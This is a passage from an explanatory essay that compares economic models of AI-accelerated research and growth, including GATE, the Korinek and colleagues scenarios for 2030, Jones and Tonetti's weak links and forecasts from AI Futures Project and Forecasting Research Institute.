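K is the inference compute that runs AI researchers and C is their capability. Cunningham and colleagues base C on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Data from 2023 suggest that γ is between 0.15 and 0.3, so raising a model's score by one point is worth as much as running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of it. Tadepalli wanted to avoid such exchange rates between capability and number of copies, although Cunningham and colleagues apply theirs only to small improvements.

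Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three responses:

(algorithms to research effort) × (research effort to capability) × (capability to algorithms) > 1

The effect of research inputs on the efficiency of algorithms is estimated at about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year. The effect of training compute on index scores is estimated at about 6.5. The effect of index scores on research productivity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must make AI research at least about 15 per cent more productive.

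The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineers. If AI now makes Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported in a survey, their productivity has risen by 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think that survey estimate is very likely too high, and conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration over this period.

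However, that 9 per cent is an average, and they believe the effect of each point has been growing. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each point would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The calculation is therefore better evidence about the past two years than about the latest models.

Their other method gives a less explosive result. If developers divide their spending efficiently, the middle response equals γ times the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. For the response to reach 0.15, that share would have to be about half if γ is 0.3, and practically all if γ is 0.15. No developer publishes the share. It is probably still small but rising quickly, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The estimate of γ is old, and a higher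 value for current agents would lower the share needed.

In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat cheaper inference as a separate source of progress. They add its feedback to the feedback from better models, so a strong effect from quality can make up for a weak effect from quantity. Tadepalli finds this impossible. The results differ mainly because he studies the long run, while they measure the strength of the effects at a given moment. His formula also lets both quality and quantity contribute in the short run. While AI can do only half the tasks, more AI labour adds very little, even if its supply later determines whether the acceleration lasts.

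METR's study of the NanoGPT speedrun supports this. Agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while further spending on human researchers kept producing improvements. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback from running more AI researchers is currently weak.

The paper also describes how an acceleration could begin and then stop. If training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls by slightly less than half. Further savings on that process would barely reduce the total, so the acceleration is temporary unless AI can improve the other process too. In a note about the paper, two of its authors at METR call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

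Such an acceleration might also be limited to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the abilities that improve algorithms from those that are valuable in the wider economy. AI could become far better at work that a program can check, such as optimising code or proving theorems, without improving as much at work that is harder to judge. The feedback loop depends only on the abilities that improve algorithms, so AI research could accelerate for some time before economic output did.

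## How economic projections combine the two

Only a tiny part of the workforce does AI research, so to project the output of a whole economy, economists must also decide how much of everyone else's work AI can do and how many machines firms can buy to do it. The main projections use similar mathematics, but they put the number and quality of AI workers in different parts of their equations, which explains much of the difference between their results.

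### From one chip to world output

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) simulates a world economy in which people invest in chips and AI research, AI takes over more work, and part of the extra output pays for more chips. It includes both the share of tasks AI can do and the number of "digital workers" on each of those tasks. Epoch AI calls these the extensive and intensive margins of automation, respectively. Both depend on effective compute, which is the number of operations chips perform multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

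Take one H100 chip that runs for a year and performs about 3 × 10^22 operations. If it runs a trained model, the number of AI workers it supports depends on what they do. GATE places every task on a scale from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. For a task at position i,

operations per AI worker per year = 10^(15 + 9i)

Epoch AI based the lower end on early software for reading printed characters, and the upper end on an estimate for the human brain, multiplied by 10 to 100 because brains are very efficient.

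| Position of the task | Operations per AI worker per year | AI workers per H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (easiest) | 10^15 | 32 million |
| 0.5 | 3 × 10^19 | 1,000 |
| 0.75 | 6 × 10^21 | 6 |
| 1 (hardest) | 10^24 | 0.03 |

Cunningham's figure of one AI worker per chip fits a task about five sixths of the way along this scale.

The chip could instead help train a larger model, which widens the range of tasks AI can do. At the start of the simulation, AI can do about 10 per cent of tasks. The share begins to rise once effective training compute passes roughly 10^30.5 operations, and it reaches 100 per cent at 10^36.5. Between those points, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 percentage points, and each doubling adds four to five.

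Training also affects the number of workers. A model can attempt tasks somewhat beyond its training if it uses more compute at run time, but the compute needed rises with the square of the shortfall in training. If the task at position 0.5 needs ten times as much training as the current model has had, each AI worker needs 100 times as much compute to run, and the H100 supports ten of them instead of 1,000. Once developers have trained the larger model, the same chip supports 1,000 again. Tasks that need more than about 300 times the training of the largest existing model remain impossible, however much compute is used at run time.

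GATE counts all software efficiency gains as extra effective compute, so they help with both training and running models. Epoch AI acknowledges that this hides the difference between improvements that make familiar tasks cheaper and those that let AI do new tasks, but it considered the relationship between the two too poorly understood to model them separately. Tadepalli separated them the following year, though only with rough proxies for each.

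### Why 30 per cent automation can bring 20 per cent growth

Human and AI workers on the same task simply add up in GATE. The tasks then combine with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.61, and the result enters a Cobb-Douglas function alongside capital. If AI workers are plentiful and people can move to the tasks that AI cannot do, effective labour has the same kind of ceiling as research output in Tadepalli's model:

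| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling on effective labour, compared with humans alone | Rise in the ceiling from one more percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times | 3% |
| 30% | 2.5 times | 4% |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 5% |
| 70% | 21 times | 9% |
| 90% | 345 times | 31% |

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised to find that world growth could exceed 20 per cent a year when AI could do only 30 per cent of tasks. The ceiling is fairly low when AI can do that share, but it rises quickly if AI keeps learning new tasks. If the share goes from 30 to 38 per cent within a year, the ceiling rises by 36 per cent, which is enough for 22 per cent more output without any extra capital. If the share stopped at 30 per cent, growth would soon slow down, because further AI workers could only do more of the same tasks. Growth above 30 per cent a year requires AI that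 can do about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks.

In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. One reason the simulation is much too fast is that a single planner makes every investment decision and knows that full automation is coming. The planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, whereas actual spending on AI hardware and data centres has only recently approached $1 trillion a year.

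Epoch AI added three optional restrictions to its model: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that AI will ever do more than 30 per cent of tasks, and people whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks. With all three in place, the economy still grows by 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. This makes the link between automation and fast growth more believable than the dates the model projects.

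Epoch AI's GATE model relies on the generous assumption that AI can replace people at every task without needing a body. Epoch AI acknowledges that in practice, AI would need robots for physical work. But the model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which would make growth faster.

GATE also doesn't model superhuman ability. Once AI can do every human task, the planner stops training models because better ones would add nothing. From then on, only the number of AI workers matters, as in Cunningham's thought experiment. Epoch AI warns that GATE probably makes poor predictions from about this point.

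### Three scenarios for the United States in 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) sets the quality of AI directly and derives the amount of AI labour from it, in a model of the American economy until 2030. It uses three scenarios to show what different assumptions about AI would imply, without assigning them probabilities.

Five inputs describe AI. The first is the share of human work that AI can affect, and the second is how much of that work people do with AI. The third is the productivity gain from using it. The fourth is the share of AI use that replaces a worker instead of helping one, and the fifth is how many new human tasks appear for each task that AI takes over.

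| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

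Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 per cent a year.

The first and third inputs measure quality, since they correspond roughly to the range of AI workers and their efficiency within it. The second measures adoption. To a first approximation, their product determines how much AI raises total factor productivity:

rise in productivity = 0.6 × (work affected) × (share done with AI) × (gain)

The 0.6 is labour's share of income. The gain enters as a natural logarithm, so a gain of 57 per cent counts as 0.45. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in more capital.

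All three scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 per cent of work and people used it for 10 per cent of that, or about 1.4 per cent of all work. In the extreme scenario, this share grows more than twentyfold in three and a half years.

The 14 per cent figure probably understates what AI could do, because it comes from records of how people used Claude in late 2025 and leaves out tasks for which few people used Claude. The 2030 values also rely on ratings of what AI could feasibly do that researchers published in 2024, before today's agents existed. The scenarios are therefore better for seeing what follows from each assumption than for judging which scenario is likely.

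### Capital in place of a number of AI workers

The number of AI workers is not one of the model's five inputs. When AI takes over a task, the task moves from labour to capital, so an AI worker is additional capital. The model doesn't distinguish chips from buildings or other machines. As firms automate more work, they compete for capital, which raises its rental price, and people supply more of it. The capital stock grows by 3 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in the rental price.

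That elasticity of 3 represents everything that determines how many AI workers firms can obtain. Korinek and colleagues set it higher than five years of saving at past rates would imply because much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which companies can finance from around the world and install within a year or two. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56 per cent larger than it would have been without AI.

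The size of the gain depends on the supply of AI labour. With an elasticity of 1, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 per cent above its level without AI, instead of 32 per cent. If firms could rent unlimited capital at the old price, GDP would be 43 per cent above that level. Removing every limit on the number of AI workers would thus make the 32 per cent gain only about a third larger.

The supply of capital has a larger effect on wages. In the extreme scenario, average wages are 9 per cent lower than without AI if the elasticity is 1, and 30 per cent higher if capital is unlimited. Wages also fell in the model where only the number of AI workers grows, because those workers multiplied faster than the capital that all workers needed.

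### Why the extreme scenario is far below a yearly doubling

Growth of 15 per cent a year would be the fastest in the United States since the Second World War, but Cunningham expects output to double every year. The difference comes from several restrictions in Korinek and colleagues' model. The table applies their formulas to the extreme scenario, adding one restriction at a time. The last row is their own result. The other rows leave out the effect of new ideas, which adds less than 1 per cent by 2030.

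| Assumption | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| AI does all cognitive work, about 62% of the total, for free | 7.1 times |
| AI does only 30% of all work, still for free | 2.0 times |
| AI raises productivity on that work by 123%, instead of doing it for free | 1.58 times |
| Capital becomes more expensive as firms demand more | 1.43 times |
| Displaced workers take time to find new jobs | 1.32 times |

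Even in the first row, output can double fewer than three times in total, so it could not double every year for long under any version of this scenario. People still do all the physical work, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, so that work limits total output.

Adoption makes the next largest difference. AI can affect half of all work in the extreme scenario, but people use it for only 60 per cent of that half. Unemployment also reduces the gain, since nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are looking for jobs by 2030.

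The growth rate of 15 per cent also depends on how fast AI spreads. The five inputs imply that AI's share of all work rises from about 17 to 30 per cent during 2029. It could not keep rising at that pace for more than a few years, because it cannot exceed 62 per cent. Growth would then slow down again unless robots took over physical work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which they say is largely why their projections stop at 2030.

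### The small role of research

Research adds little to growth in these scenarios. Spending on research is a slowly rising share of GDP, so if AI makes the economy a third larger, the research budget also grows by a third. In the extreme scenario this would eventually raise the stock of ideas by about 10 per cent, but ideas accumulate slowly, and by 2030 the stock is only 0.6 per cent larger.

One reason is that research in the model uses the same mix of work as the rest of the economy, so a laboratory depends on physical work as much as the average business does. This assumption may be reasonable for drug development but seems too pessimistic for software, where AI could do nearly all the work.

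New ideas also don't improve AI in this model. Korinek and colleagues explain that any gains from AI improving itself are "hard-coded" into the inputs, so the extreme scenario assumes rapid progress without explaining its source. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an introduction to the scenarios for general readers, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Several economists reviewed a draft, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. Others saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment.

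Korinek and colleagues accept that their estimate for research is probably a lower bound. An underestimate matters less for GDP in 2030 than for later years, because even large changes in the growth of ideas take years to accumulate.

### Weak links

Jones, who helped write the scenarios, has also studied past automation with Tonetti. Their paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), finds that machines' productivity on the tasks they perform has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Over 30 years, a 3-point gap multiplies machines' productivity relative to people's by about 2.4. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

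Most of the benefit therefore comes after a machine takes over a task, as the machine keeps getting better while people improve slowly. This suggests that the first AI system able to do a job may have little effect on output, and that later improvements in cost and competence matter more.

Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". With an elasticity of 0.5, if an activity that makes up 2 per cent of the economy becomes free and unlimited, output rises by about 2 per cent, or 4 per cent if the people who used to do it move to other work. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth will accelerate only when AI has taken over the vast majority of weak links. Tadepalli's formula implies the same if AI labour is plentiful,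 because output then rises most steeply as AI takes over the last few tasks.

The timing is less clear. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports a projection by Jones and Tonetti in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario applies the pace of Moore's law to everything and reaches annual growth of 13 per cent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because of earlier automation.

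Cunningham makes a similar objection. He thinks economists who stress weak links find modest effects because they assume that AGI is decades away, and he asks why they are so confident. This objection seems right, because weak links determine how much output a given amount of automation allows, but we can infer little from them about how quickly automation will happen. The historical record is a poor guide to its speed if, as Besiroglu argues, AI can take over many tasks at once.

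### Feedback between areas of research

Korinek also worked with Davidson, Halperin and Houlden on a 2026 model that includes the feedback missing from the scenarios. It has an innovation network, in which progress in one area of research helps others. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts the model with the work of Jones and Tonetti, because its growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough.

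A simple example shows why a network makes acceleration easier. Suppose that each doubling in the quality of AI software leads, through its effect on research, to 0.6 further doublings of software quality and 0.5 doublings of chip performance, and that each doubling of chip performance leads to 0.6 further doublings of chip performance and 0.5 of software quality. Progress in either area would slow down on its own, because each doubling would lead to only 0.6 of another. If both double together, each gains 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1, further doublings, so progress in both accelerates.

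Feedback of this kind can make up for weak returns in a single area. Tadepalli studies a software intelligence explosion in which the stock of chips is fixed, so better hardware can't contribute. If the returns to software research are slightly below one, progress could still accelerate once AI improved chips as well. The acceleration would probably be slower, because building new factories and equipment would take much longer than updating software.

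### Copies, speed and judgement in AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts AI's abilities rather than GDP. The model it published in December 2025 divides AI research into coding, which researchers need to set up and run experiments, and judgement, which they need to choose experiments and interpret results.

Extra copies of an AI and faster copies both add coding labour, but extra copies add less because of a penalty for working in parallel. Coding labour then combines with computing power to determine how many experiments researchers can complete. If computing power is scarce, extra copies soon stop helping. Better judgement multiplies the value of every experiment, an effect that Tadepalli's model leaves out.

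In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts sharply earlier. All the forecasters who contributed to the update now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow its development. Previously, even the forecaster who expected it soonest gave only a 50 per cent chance that it would arrive before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

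The main evidence for these forecasts is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one developer. Such estimates are uncertain, and a speed-up doesn't show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. But if the forecasts are right, AI will be able to do far more by 2030 than it does in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

Even if AI could do all cognitive work in 2030, output might not be much higher than in the extreme scenario. If people still used AI for only 60 per cent of that work, free AI would raise output to about 2.6 times its level without AI, compared with 2.0 times in the extreme scenario. Adoption and physical work would matter more to the economy as a whole than any further improvement in AI's cognitive abilities.

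### What experts expect from very capable AI

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, asked experts how different rates of AI progress would affect the economy. In its "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. It completes years of research in months or days, and robots can find their way around any home.

Cunningham reports that the experts expect annual growth between 2025 and 2050 to be only about 1.5 percentage points higher in this case than with slow progress. That would make the economy about 45 per cent larger by 2050. When only the number of AI workers grows, output increases by more than 45 per cent within two years.

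Cunningham finds the experts' moderate growth forecasts for the rapid scenario hard to understand, since the scenario is close to his own definition of AGI and leaves another 20 years for further progress. Some people have told him they gave moderate forecasts because AGI might raise or lower GDP. If that were the reason, the experts should have given a much wider range of outcomes. Instead, even their pessimistic forecasts (the level they think growth has only a 10 per cent chance of falling below) tend to be higher in the rapid scenario than when they make no assumption about AI. He concludes that they expect rapid progress to be good for growth but not to transform it.

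His objection is strong, although if AI can do most tasks, the remaining ones could still be bottlenecks. With the elasticity of 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues use, free AI would make the economy 45 per cent larger by doing only 17 per cent of all work. If AI can do 80 per cent of tasks, the experts' answer fits an economy that uses AI for about a fifth of those tasks two decades after it became able to do them. Regulation or much stronger bottlenecks could also explain the answer, but the growth figures alone don't show which explanation the experts had in mind.

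Korinek and colleagues asked nearly 11,000 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but not how fast the economy would grow. They put the answers into their model. The median result was growth of 5.3 per cent a year by 2030, over 3 percentage points more than without AI. The two surveys cover different people and periods, but the contrast suggests that people's beliefs about AI's abilities may imply faster growth than they predict when asked about it directly.

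### The projections compared

| Projection | What varies | What stays fixed or is left out | Resulting growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham | Number of AI workers, which doubles every year | Ability of each AI worker | 26% in the first year and 91% in the tenth, with technology constant |
| Epoch AI, GATE | Share of tasks AI can do and number of AI workers | Technology outside AI, superhuman ability | 2 to 20 times the usual 3% a year during automation |
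| Potlogea and Ho, GATE with added restrictions | The same, with less investment | Displaced workers cannot change tasks | 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks |
| Korinek and colleagues | Range, adoption and productivity of AI, with capital responding to its price | Robotics, feedback from research to AI | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% in the year to 2030 |
| Jones and Tonetti | Share of tasks automated and productivity of machines | Low elasticity of substitution between tasks | 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario, according to Bayesian Investor |
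| Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek | Automation and progress across linked areas of research | Bottlenecks between tasks remain | Can accelerate without limit if automation is fast enough |
| AI Futures Project | Copies, speed and judgement of AI researchers | The wider economy | No GDP forecast |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Pace of AI progress | No common model, since experts use their own judgement | About 1.5 percentage points a year more with rapid than with slow progress |
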